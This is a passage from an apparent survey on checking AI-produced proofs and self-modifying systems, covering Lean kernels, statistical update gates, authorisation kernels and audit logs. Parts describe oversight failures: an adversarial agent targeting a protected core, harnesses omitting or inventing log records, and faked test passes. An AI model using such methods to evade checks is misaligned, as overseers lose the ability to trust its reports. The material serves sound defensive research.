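A third defence compares the submitted statement with the original. To use comparator, the person who sets the problem supplies a challenge file containing the statement and a placeholder for the proof. Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly this statement using only permitted axioms, and runs a kernel to check the proof. SafeVerify, which is listed on Lean's package index, Reservoir, compares two compiled files in a similar way. The PutnamBench leaderboard has used it for some submissions.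 Neither tool helps if the challenge file misstates the problem, because a kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

Checking a proof with several independent kernels protects against a fault in any one of them. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection, had 36 checkers by December 2026. An honest mistake gets through only if it happens to trigger a fault in every kernel used, which is very unlikely, but an attacker can exploit a different fault in each, as Kumar did with two kernels. If each of three kernels independently has a 1/2 chance of containing an unknown fault that an attacker could use, the chance that all three do is 1/8. The attacker must also fit all three exploits into a single proof, which may be impossible, so the true risk is lower. Code or ideas shared between the kernels would raise it.

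### Kernels with proofs of their own

A proof about the kernel can rule out such faults entirely, which testing cannot do. Mario Carneiro has worked for years on verifying lean4lean, a Lean checker written in Lean. That work was unfinished in July 2026, and Breitner looked for a quicker way.

Breitner first tried a checker that justified each of its steps. Starting from nanoda's code, he and Claude wrote a version that represented every Lean expression e as a set [e]. Whenever the checker simplified e to e′, it also had to prove that [e] = [e′], and whenever it worked out that e had type t, it had to prove that [e] was a member of [t]. A small set theory kernel, built in the style of LCF, checked these proofs. Even if such a checker contained mistakes, each proof it accepted would be safe. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the extra proofs made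 it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it.

One by-product was a tool that rebuilds any Lean data type from a handful of basic ones. This is useful because the handling of nested types, where the second July fault lay, is one of the harder parts of a kernel to get right. Breitner then wrote con-leche, a checker with a proof about its own code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports formal proofs, relative to set theory, that neither con-leche nor a second checker, con-ron, can accept a false proof.

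With these proofs, users no longer have to trust the kernel's code, and they trust set theory instead of Lean's logic. They must still trust the compiler, the runtime and the hardware. Con-leche is a Lean program, so a fault in Lean's runtime could make it behave differently from the code that the proof covers.

### Gödel's limit

The words "relative to set theory" are needed because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer can check its proofs.

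If Lean's logic is consistent, it cannot prove without further assumptions that a kernel accepting everything the logic permits will never accept a proof of False. Such a proof would establish the logic's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The proof therefore needs an outside assumption, such as the consistency of a sufficiently strong set theory. Mathematicians have worked with the standard axioms of set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence that the axioms are consistent but not a proof. Gödel's theorem puts the same limit on a system that must prove its successor trustworthy before approving it.

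Gödel's theorem concerns only whether the rules of Lean's logic are consistent, so it does not prevent Lean from proving that a program follows those rules exactly. Such a proof would have ruled out the July faults, which were departures from the rules. A proof in Lean that its own logic is consistent would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency.

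### What consistency is enough for

A consistent theory can still prove some false statements. Safety theorems of the form "no violation ever occurs" are an exception, provided the theory can carry out ordinary calculations and a computer can run the model exactly. Write Viol(n) for "the modelled system breaks the rule at step n". The safety theorem is then a Π₁ statement:

For every n, not Viol(n).

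Suppose the theory proves the safety theorem although it is false, and the violation comes at step 7,200. Running the model for 7,200 steps shows the violation. The theory can reproduce each step of that run, so it proves Viol(7,200). It also proves not-Viol(7,200) from the safety theorem, so it is inconsistent. If the system receives inputs, n can encode the inputs together with the number of steps, and the argument is the same.

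This argument would apply to the travel contract if the models of the tools were exact programs. Lean's logic would then only need to be consistent for a proven claim that no clause is ever broken in the model to be true. The argument does not apply directly to the car, because its model includes continuous motion, which a computer can generally only approximate.

It also fails for liveness, because a consistent theory can prove a false claim that something will eventually happen. Take a consistent theory T to which Gödel's theorem applies, and add the false axiom "a search through all proofs in T eventually finds a contradiction". T cannot refute this axiom, because that would mean proving its own consistency, so the enlarged theory is also consistent. Yet it proves that the search will succeed, when in fact the search runs forever.

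A kernel with a fault like those of July 2026 accepts proofs of False. The theory it enforces in practice is therefore inconsistent, even if the logic in its manual is consistent, and the argument then gives no protection.

### Who checks the checker?

DeMillo and Lipton argue that formal checking only moves the need for trust. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticism and reuse. They now object that a reader of a machine-checked proof must trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system beneath it. They cite Ken Thompson, who in 1984 described a compiler that adds a back door to certain programs and to new copies of itself, so that nobody can find it by reading the source code. They also warn that a single undetected flaw in a core library could make any statement provable in all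 the work built on it.

DeMillo and Lipton are wrong to include the language model's reasoning among the things a reader must trust, because the kernel checks the finished proof however the model arrived at it. A flaw in a library is also less final than they suggest, because anyone can recheck the whole library with a repaired or different kernel. But they are right that no checker can provide certainty, since each checker would itself need checking.

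Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, co-founded the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops it. The response in slides from Lean is that nobody has to rely on one particular kernel, because anyone can write and submit another, and disagreements between two kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. After the July faults, the Lean FRO promised to invest in more independent checkers and more testing.

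Checking a proof with several kernels does not give certainty, but it increases the number of separate things that would have to fail together. To get a false proof past kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean, a back door like Thompson's would have to affect several compilers in coordinated ways. If the logic itself were inconsistent, however, correct kernels would all accept the same proof of False, and adding more kernels would not expose the problem. A proof that the logic is consistent relative to set theory covers this case.

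### Seventeen million lines

Much now depends on these checkers. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) used Lean to check answers to 22,028,942 questions about which algebraic laws imply which others. *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* (Mehta) reports that AI agents at the company Axiom Math turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. In both cases people could at least read the underlying mathematics or sample the results.

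On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, which Alpöge says in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, is too long for any human to check. Almost all the evidence that the proof is correct therefore comes from the checkers.

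The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, following four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College had published on 12 November for any proof "checked in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* summarises them. One is whether the formal statement is correct, and Alpöge had used the definition already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Another is whether the code compiles, and dozens of people reported that it did and that they obtained the same export file. Comparator and con-leche each confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. The last question is whether the proof exploits a fault in Lean.

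Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published detailed results on the evening of the announcement:

| Checker | Result | Time for the full export |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files | – |
| nanoda | Accepted the full export | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, current version | Accepted the full export | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
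| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them after a limit on steps was raised | – |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | Declined, because they did not support one data type in the proof | – |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron show that a verified checker's caution can leave it unable to judge a valid proof. The audit found only the three standard axioms.

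Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a model related to the proposer helped run the checkers. This would be a serious weakness if nobody else had repeated the work, but Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Sutherland also published the exported proof, about 61.6 billion bytes, with digital fingerprints and instructions for checking it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced the file byte for byte.

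The communities' statement lists the official kernel among the programs that checked the export. In Sutherland's own series, two runs with that kernel were unfinished on 22 November, though it had already accepted every file separately. The proof could be wrong only if each of several kernels had a fault that let the error through. One of them, con-leche, has been proved free of such faults, assuming that set theory is consistent and the compiled program behaves as written. Together, these checks are much stronger evidence than any single kernel could have given in July.

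In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, noted that the rules predate AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and said that no human understands it yet.

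## Checking updates to the learning system

The kernels that accepted the Riemann proof each checked a finished object. A proposed update to the proposer's weights, policy, code or tools is harder to check because the updated proposer will later act in situations that nobody has tested.

The battery's owner can install a retrained language model without evaluating it, because the checker still tests every action. The update itself needs checking if the owner cares about something the invariant doesn't cover, such as the electricity bill. It also needs checking if an earlier guarantee applied only to the old proposer, or if the update could alter the checker.

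### Why proofs about large networks are rare

Suppose one artificial neuron controls the battery. It reads the charge s and adds max(0, 8 − s) kilowatt-hours. If s is below 8, the charge rises to 8, and otherwise it does not change. These two cases prove that a charge between 0 and 10 stays between 0 and 10.

Each additional neuron of this kind can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them may have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification programs can discard many cases at once, so they can prove some properties of small networks. A large language model has millions of neurons, and each word it writes becomes part of its next input.

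Proving properties of a network is hard for reasons besides its size. Nobody has written a formula for "gives good advice", and a property that does have a formula may be false of the network, as it was for the driving network that Prebet and colleagues analysed. Retraining also changes the weights, so engineers would have to redo the proof after every update.

Engineers therefore check something narrower. They prove a property of a small network, measure performance on held-out data (data not used to produce the update), or limit what the update may change and what permissions the result will have.

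### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter rule in 2003. His *Gödel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its starting software includes axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself and a utility function, which scores outcomes. A proof searcher works through possible proofs until it finds one for a statement of this form:

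expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of continuing to search

The machine then switches to the rewritten code. The rule is demanding because it compares each rewrite with further searching, so a rewrite that helps a little will fail if continuing the search is expected to produce a much better one. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) states the consequence as the Global Optimality Theorem: any rewrite the machine carries out is the best choice available, given the axioms. The machine can even replace its proof searcher if it proves that doing so is useful.

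All this applies only if a change can be proved useful, and the difficulty of proving that is the main reason the Gödel machine has remained theoretical. Suppose the program considers lowering its learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Whether that helps depends on data the program has not seen, so the proof would need a mathematical model of the data and of how the whole network responds to training. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) identifies this difficulty. The axioms can include probabilities, but the model and the proof are hard to obtain for a complex learning system.

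A completed proof would still depend on its premises. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the program must assume prior probabilities for the environments it might be in, and that these are arbitrary, so its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical estimates. The 2007 paper claims that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. That may be true of provable improvements, but engineers regularly adopt changes they have tested and could not have proved useful. A Gödel machine could not adopt such changes.

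### Testing an update instead of proving it

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, settled for a high probability. Their Seldonian algorithms, named after a fictional character, must satisfy:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the model or policy that the algorithm a produces from it, and g measures undesirable behaviour, where values above zero are unacceptable. The user chooses g and δ. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the data lead the algorithm to return an unacceptable result.

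The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it. The test computes an upper bound on g from the candidate's average score, and the algorithm returns the candidate only if this bound is at or below zero. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". The test needs separate data because a candidate chosen for looking safe on some data will tend to look safe on the same data again.

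In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the two groups' average errors within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%. In a second experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The standard method often proposed changes that made low blood sugar more common, although its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and could improve the treatment with one to five months of data.

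The 95% for the student grades is approximate because those versions assume things that are not exactly true, such as that averages are normally distributed. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier preprint, reports that strict versions tend to need too much data to be practical.

### An error budget for a series of updates

A Seldonian guarantee of this kind covers one decision. An agent that keeps improving itself may test hundreds of updates, and a 5% chance of error on each one adds up, as it does when a proposer retries.

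Wu, Yin and colleagues replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and limit the probability that the system ever adopts an update that is no improvement. They divide a total error budget δ among the attempts. One way to do this gives attempt number k the allowance:

α_k = 6δ/(π²k²)

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the allowances never total more than δ, however many attempts the system makes. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.030, the second 0.0076 and the tenth 0.0003. The probability of any error is therefore at most 0.05, even if the attempts influence each other. Failed attempts also use up their allowances. The system must freeze each candidate and reserve its allowance before seeing the test data.

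In a simple version of the test, the current system and the candidate do the same n tasks and receive scores between 0 and 1. With X̄ for the candidate's average advantage, the system adopts the candidate only if:

X̄ − √(2 ln(1/α_k)/n) > 0

The left side is a lower confidence bound on the true advantage. If the candidate is no better, the bound exceeds zero with probability at most α_k. With 10,000 tasks, a candidate has to lead by more than 2.6 percentage points at the first attempt and 5.0 points at the hundredth, so small improvements are harder to accept at later attempts.

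This test is valid only if the system fixes n in advance. Another version, which statisticians call anytime-valid, lets the system look at the results after every task. The system starts with an imaginary 1 euro and bets half of its current money on the candidate in each task. A clear win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a clear loss halves it. If the candidate is no better, the money is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α_k euros is at most α_k. At the first attempt the target is 33 euros, which nine clear wins in a row would reach.

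Wu, Yin and colleagues ran two attempts with an image classifier, using a slightly different budget and an exact test. In the first, the candidate was trained with a lower learning rate. Of 25,000 sampled images, 3,941 were classified correctly only by the candidate and 954 only by the current version, so the system adopted the candidate. On separate images, this update raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development, but in the test it alone was right on 401 images and the current version alone on 405, so the system kept the current version. These two attempts show that the procedure can be run, but they are too few to show how often it errs.

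The budget itself had mixed results in their simulations. On one numerical task, adopting whatever passed a short screening led to at least one false improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 simulated series. The budgeted test led to none but used about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test at every attempt also led to none, with fewer evaluations than the budgeted test. In another set of simulations, the budget cut the share of series with an error from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. However, nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the final systems were worse because it also blocked useful updates. A strict budget is therefore worthwhile mainly where a single bad update would do serious damage.

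### What an average score hides

An update can raise the average and still break things that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that rewrite their own harness, the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. Such an agent usually starts from tasks it has failed. With Z for its failure rate, L for the amount by which the repairs raise the overall average, and d for the largest average change allowed on the other tasks, they show that:

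overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)d

If the agent fails 30% of tasks, the repairs add 6 points, and d is 5 points, then losses on the other 70% of tasks can subtract at most 3.5 points. The net gain is therefore at least 2.5 points. The full rule also subtracts a margin for measurement error.

This caution limits how far an agent can improve. An agent that fails only 4% of tasks can gain at most 4 points, but the rule sets aside 4.8 points for possible losses, so it would reject even a perfect successor. Cai and colleagues offer another rule for this situation, based on the candidate's measured losses.

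A further difficulty arises when the agent generates the data used to judge it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026), which builds on the gate from *Statistical Gödel Machines*, leaves open whether the guarantees still hold in that case. In single runs on 52 programming tasks, the system solved four more tasks with one strong model and five more with another. But Sengupta left the gate for harness edits out of these runs because it took too long, so the results are not evidence about that gate.

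*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that a self-modifying system keeps general guarantees about learning from data only if the complexity of the models it can reach stays bounded. Without a bound, the system could move to models flexible enough to fit any data. Testing one frozen candidate on fresh data doesn't require this condition, but it still measures only the chosen score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that performance on the true objective can get worse because the score differs from that objective, even if the system never changes its goals.

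### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

A statistical gate is useless if an update can edit the test. Wu, Yin and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, the test data and the error accounts in a protected layer that no candidate may change. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) also keeps its safeguards in parts the agent cannot modify. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows edits to the evaluator only when the local evaluator has diverged from the real one.

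*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) presents an authorisation program built to enforce such a boundary. The program runs in a separate process from the AI system, and consequential actions, including self-modifications, must pass through it to take effect. If it does not respond, or its answer has an invalid signature, the action does not run, which engineers call failing closed.

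The proofs cover a small part of the program. Z3, a solver for logical formulas, proved on a formal model that a gate configured to fail closed opens only if the program has allowed the action and no communication error has occurred. Kani, a tool that checks Rust code for every possible input, verified the function that decides whether to send a request after recent failures. This function has three states and two yes-or-no inputs, so an ordinary test also covers all twelve cases. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the policy rules, the signatures and the log but did not prove them correct.

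The authorisation program was then tested on an exact replica of a production system that modifies its own components. An adversarial agent proposed 1,000 modifications, of which 704 targeted the protected core, including the policy and the authorisation program itself. The program refused all 704 and allowed the other 296. With the operator's kill switch on, it refused 300 more, including 91 harmless ones.

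The result supports the claim that no attempt got permission to alter the core. The number 704 makes the evidence look broader than it is, because every refusal came from the same rule, which requires the operator's approval for changes to the core. The adversary could forge approvals and create its own keys, but the test assumed that it could not read the operator's signing key. Dobrin and Chmiel, who ran the test, work at ARYA Labs, which developed the program. No outside team had attacked a live deployment.

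The 296 accepted changes counted as benign because they lay outside the core, so the test does not show whether they were good. Such a change would have passed even if it made the system's predictions worse. Dobrin and Chmiel did not confirm that the authorised changes persisted, and they left for future work a policy on which self-modifications to permit.

### L3M: new tools without new permissions

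*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that write their own tools. L3M is a harness developed at Amazon and written in Lean. It represents each permission, such as reading certain folders or contacting certain websites, as a token that ordinary code cannot create. Each operation requires the matching token.

An agent can write a program and have the harness add it as a tool, but this gives the agent no new permissions. The program must list the kinds of operation it uses. For example, a program that counts unfinished items in a folder lists only file reading. If its code also fetched a web page, it would fail Lean's type check. If the program also listed network access, the harness would offer it only to an agent that already had the network token.

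Lean's kernel has checked theorems about the code that runs, including that no agent can grant itself permissions and that a new agent never starts with more permissions than its creator had. The theorem about new tools is narrower than the design's aim, because it establishes only that every component a program names directly is approved. No theorem covers the whole process of loading a program. The build process, not a proof, prevents agents from forging tokens. Eisenach and colleagues do not claim a safety theorem for a whole session.

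As with the Unfireable Safety Kernel, these limits do not make an accepted change good. A tool with permission to edit files can fill them with nonsense. Eisenach and colleagues measured usefulness on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, with Claude Opus 5 and three attempts per task:

| Configuration | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, all permission checks off | 59.5% |
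| L3M with a command shell, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M, only tools whose effects are reversible or limited in advance | 27.0% |
| The same, without programs the agent writes | 24.3% |

The agents' own programs changed the result by one task. Eisenach and colleagues ran these tests themselves. They had not yet tuned L3M, so the gap with Claude Code may shrink. They report no measured gain from using L3M to improve agents.

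An agent can also propose changes to L3M's own source code. A change that makes a theorem false will not compile, but one that weakens the theorem's statement may. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the agent hold the specification and judge every proposed change against it.

### Replacing the checker

Protecting the checker from every update also prevents anyone from improving it. Suppose a checker accepts an action only with a proof, in a theory T, that the action is safe. It now considers a replacement that would use T in the same way. To approve the replacement for all future actions, it would have to prove this for every action a:

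If T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.

Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T proves X. If a checker using T could prove "if T proves this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action, it could prove that every action is safe, including adding 2 kilowatt-hours to a battery that holds 9. T also proves that this action breaks the limit, so T would be inconsistent.

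The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X", and add "X is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove X. But T fails to prove X exactly when adding "X is false" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. Adding "X is false" to T therefore causes a contradiction, which means T proves X.

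In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying agents and called it the Löbian obstacle. In their setting, each agent must prove that creating its successor will achieve a fixed goal. The agent cannot do this by relying on the successor's proofs in general if the successor's reasoning is as strong as its own, so this approach fails even when the successor is an exact copy.

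One way round the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Set theory, for example, proves that ordinary arithmetic is sound. But each successor can prove less than the one before, and the series eventually runs out of strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains two further constructions from the 2013 paper, which give an endless series whose strength never falls below a chosen level. They are designed for agents that seek a proof of one goal, not for agents that weigh better and worse outcomes.

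The designer can also let the successor reason but not act, or restrict which code it may rewrite. A new program then searches for proofs while the old kernel checks each one. This avoids the problem, but the system keeps the old kernel's speed and mistakes.

Engineers who only want a faster checker for the same rules can prove that the new program accepts nothing the old one would reject. This requires no proof that T is sound, so Löb's theorem does not apply, but the new program can still have the old one's errors. Dobrin and Chmiel relied on testing instead of a proof when they moved their program from Python to Rust. The two versions gave identical results on 1,000 test requests, apart from details such as timestamps. After deployment, a daily comparison on the live system found nine differences that earlier sampled tests had missed.

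Other proposals change the agent's logic. Löb's theorem depends on three standard rules. Applied to belief, they require an agent to believe whatever follows from its beliefs, to believe everything its logic proves, and to believe that it has the beliefs it has. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Any such logic has to drop or weaken one of these rules, or restrict statements that refer to themselves, so the agent can no longer make some ordinary inferences.

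An agent can also trust its successor with high probability instead of certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note that the obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) aims only for approximate trust over a limited period. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor must also be more intelligent than the system that builds it. Approximate trust is a particular problem for a checker because it leaves room for errors that a proposer can search for.

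## What the trace records and what it can show

The battery's owner may replace the language model, the charging rules and the checker before discovering that the battery is damaged. The owner can then reconstruct an earlier decision only from what the system recorded at the time. The trace can't prevent errors by itself, but other people can use it to recheck the checker's decisions and to test whether the running system still behaves like the model of it that engineers verified.

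### What an entry should contain

This entry covers the hour in which the language model proposed adding 2 kilowatt-hours to a battery that held 9:

| Field | Entry 4,127 |
|---|---|
| Observation | Meter reads 9.0 kWh at 14:00 |
| Proposal | Add 2.0 kWh |
| Obligation | 0 ≤ 9.0 + 2.0 ≤ 10 |
| Certificate | None (the check is arithmetic) |
| Verdict | Rejected |
| Repair and its obligation | Add 1.0 kWh; 0 ≤ 9.0 + 1.0 ≤ 10; accepted |
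| Versions | Rules 3, charger model 2, checker 1.4 |
| Executed action | Add 1.0 kWh |
| Result | Meter reads 10.0 kWh at 15:00 |

The result arrives an hour after the rest, so the controller writes it as a separate line that refers to entry 4,127.

An engineer can use these fields to locate a fault. Suppose an inspection finds that the battery once reached 10.6 kilowatt-hours. If the entry for that hour has a reading of 9.6 and an accepted proposal to add 1, the checker made a mistake. If the reading was 9.0, the checker decided correctly from the numbers it had, and the fault probably lies in the meter or the charger. An entry with only "add 1, accepted" would fit both explanations.

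The trace should also include rejected proposals. A log of only accepted proposals would not show how many attempts came before each one, and that number matters when the checker can err.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent. A draft internet standard lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit records. They include the action requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email, so a record with only those fields could not show whether the travel agent sent the passport to the consulate or to the fraudster.

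### Rechecking a decision without the model

To check whether an old decision was right, a second checker needs only the obligation and the certificate. It repeats one addition for the battery and checks the agent's Lean proof again for the travel contract. Rerunning the language model would not settle the question, because the model may answer differently the second time.

SAT solvers already work this way. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which joins simple statements with "or". If it finds them, anyone can check them by substitution. If it reports that none exist, there are no values to check, so it writes a proof log. The usual format, DRAT, has been the only one supported in the main solver competitions since 2014, according to *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021). A DRAT log lists the clauses that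 the solver deduced, in order, and ends with the empty clause, which no values satisfy.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not-y
3. not-x or y
4. not-x or not-y

A proof that no values satisfy all four needs two more lines:

5. x (from 1 and 2)
6. the empty clause (from 5, 3 and 4)

To check line 5, suppose x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false, so x must be true. With x true, clause 3 requires y to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false, which proves line 6.

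The references in brackets are the hints that a newer format, LRAT, adds to DRAT. Without them the checker has to search for the clauses that produce each contradiction, and one line may take thousands of steps. With them it only follows the list, so the program is small enough to verify. (Both formats also allow lines that do not follow from earlier ones, provided they cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable.)

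In *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues introduced LRAT and built two verified checkers for it. A fast, unverified program reads the solver's DRAT log and adds LRAT's hints, and a verified checker then tests the result against the original formula. They proved for one of these checkers that if it accepts, the formula has no solution, regardless of where the log came from.

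The logs can be very large. *Happy Ending* (2024), a computer proof in geometry, avoided storing them by sending the solver's log to a verified checker while the solver was still running. But anyone who doubts the result later has to run the solver again.

Unverified checkers can accept invalid proofs. Philipp found that the widely used program drat-trim reads a number with a leading zero in base 8, so it treats variable 010 as variable 8. Given the two clauses "variable 8 is true" and "variable 010 is false", it accepted a proof that they contradict each other, though they concern different variables.

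A correct checker can also accept a valid proof of the wrong problem. One new solver ignored the commands that withdraw an assumption, so it refuted a problem that still contained the assumption. Its proof was valid, and Philipp's verified checker accepted it. Anyone rechecking a trace should therefore rebuild each obligation from the recorded observation, proposal and rules, rather than rely on the obligation written in the entry.

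### Detecting later changes to the log

Rechecking is of little use if someone has rewritten the entries. A cryptographic hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. A hash chain gives each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the one before:

h_t = H(h_{t−1}, entry_t)

The chain starts from a fixed value h₀. If someone changes entry 500, its recomputed fingerprint no longer matches the stored h₅₀₀. If they also replace h₅₀₀, the mismatch moves to entry 501, and so on to the end of the log.

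But H is public, so an attacker who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every later fingerprint and leave a log that verifies. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, notes that such a rewrite can be detected only by checking the log against a copy of the latest fingerprint kept elsewhere. To change entry 500 unnoticed, the attacker must control the log and every outside copy of h₅₀₀ or a later fingerprint. If the system also signs each fingerprint, the attacker needs the signing key, which the operator normally holds. An outside copy doesn't protect entries written after it was made. If the battery's controller sends its latest fingerprint to the insurer at midnight, an attacker at 23:30 can still rewrite that day's entries.

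To confirm that one entry belongs to a hash chain, an auditor may have to process every entry after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each entry, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. In a tree of eight entries, an auditor can recompute the root from any one entry and three other hashes. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, extended the idea to logs that keep growing. For a log of 80 million events, they estimate that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event is present, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes.

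Crosby and Wallach's tree also gives short proofs that the log under a new root contains everything in the log under an earlier root. An operator who shows the insurer one history and the owner another cannot produce such a proof linking the two, but someone has to ask for it. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering with an entry will go undiscovered if the operator knows nobody will audit that entry.

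A permanent log can conflict with a duty to erase personal data. *aiAuthZ* handles this by chaining fingerprints of the sensitive contents and storing the contents separately in encrypted form. Erasing the contents leaves the chain verifiable and the verdict on record, but nobody can then recheck a verdict that depended on the erased data.

### Actions that never reached the log

A hash chain protects a log entry only after it is written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's harness, which also keeps the agent's log, write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

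Such gaps also occur by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one model, and nothing in those records showed that they were missing.

Zhao proves that no analysis of the log alone can solve this problem. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In a second possible history, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so any method that reads only the log must give the same answer for both, even though "every email had approval" is false in the second. A single email is enough to refute the claim if a complete list of approvals has none for it.

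The remedy is a second record that the agent and its harness cannot write to. From outside the harness, Dai and colleagues logged its traffic with the model and the programs it started, then compared the two records in both directions. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The stored outside record took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked.

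The source of the second record matters. In another experiment, the harness changed failed test results to passes before they reached either the model or the log, so the record of model traffic contained the same false results. A separate record of whether each test program had reported success or failure exposed all 11 cases.

A checker's trace has the same gap, because an action that bypasses the checker leaves no entry. A separate meter on the battery's charger could reveal such an action, for example by showing that 3 kilowatt-hours flowed in an hour when the trace lists no action. For the travel agent, the bank's statement and the mail server's log can do the same.

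### Replaying the trace through the model

Engineers prove an invariant for a model, but the program that runs may differ from the model. Replaying the trace tests for such differences by checking whether the model allows the recorded steps, much as Tycho's verifier tested a program against recorded moves in a game.

Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, did this for programs that run on several computers at once. Let S be the set of runs the model allows, and T the set of runs that fit the log, with any possible value for whatever the log leaves out. The log passes if at least one run is in both sets:

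S ∩ T ≠ ∅

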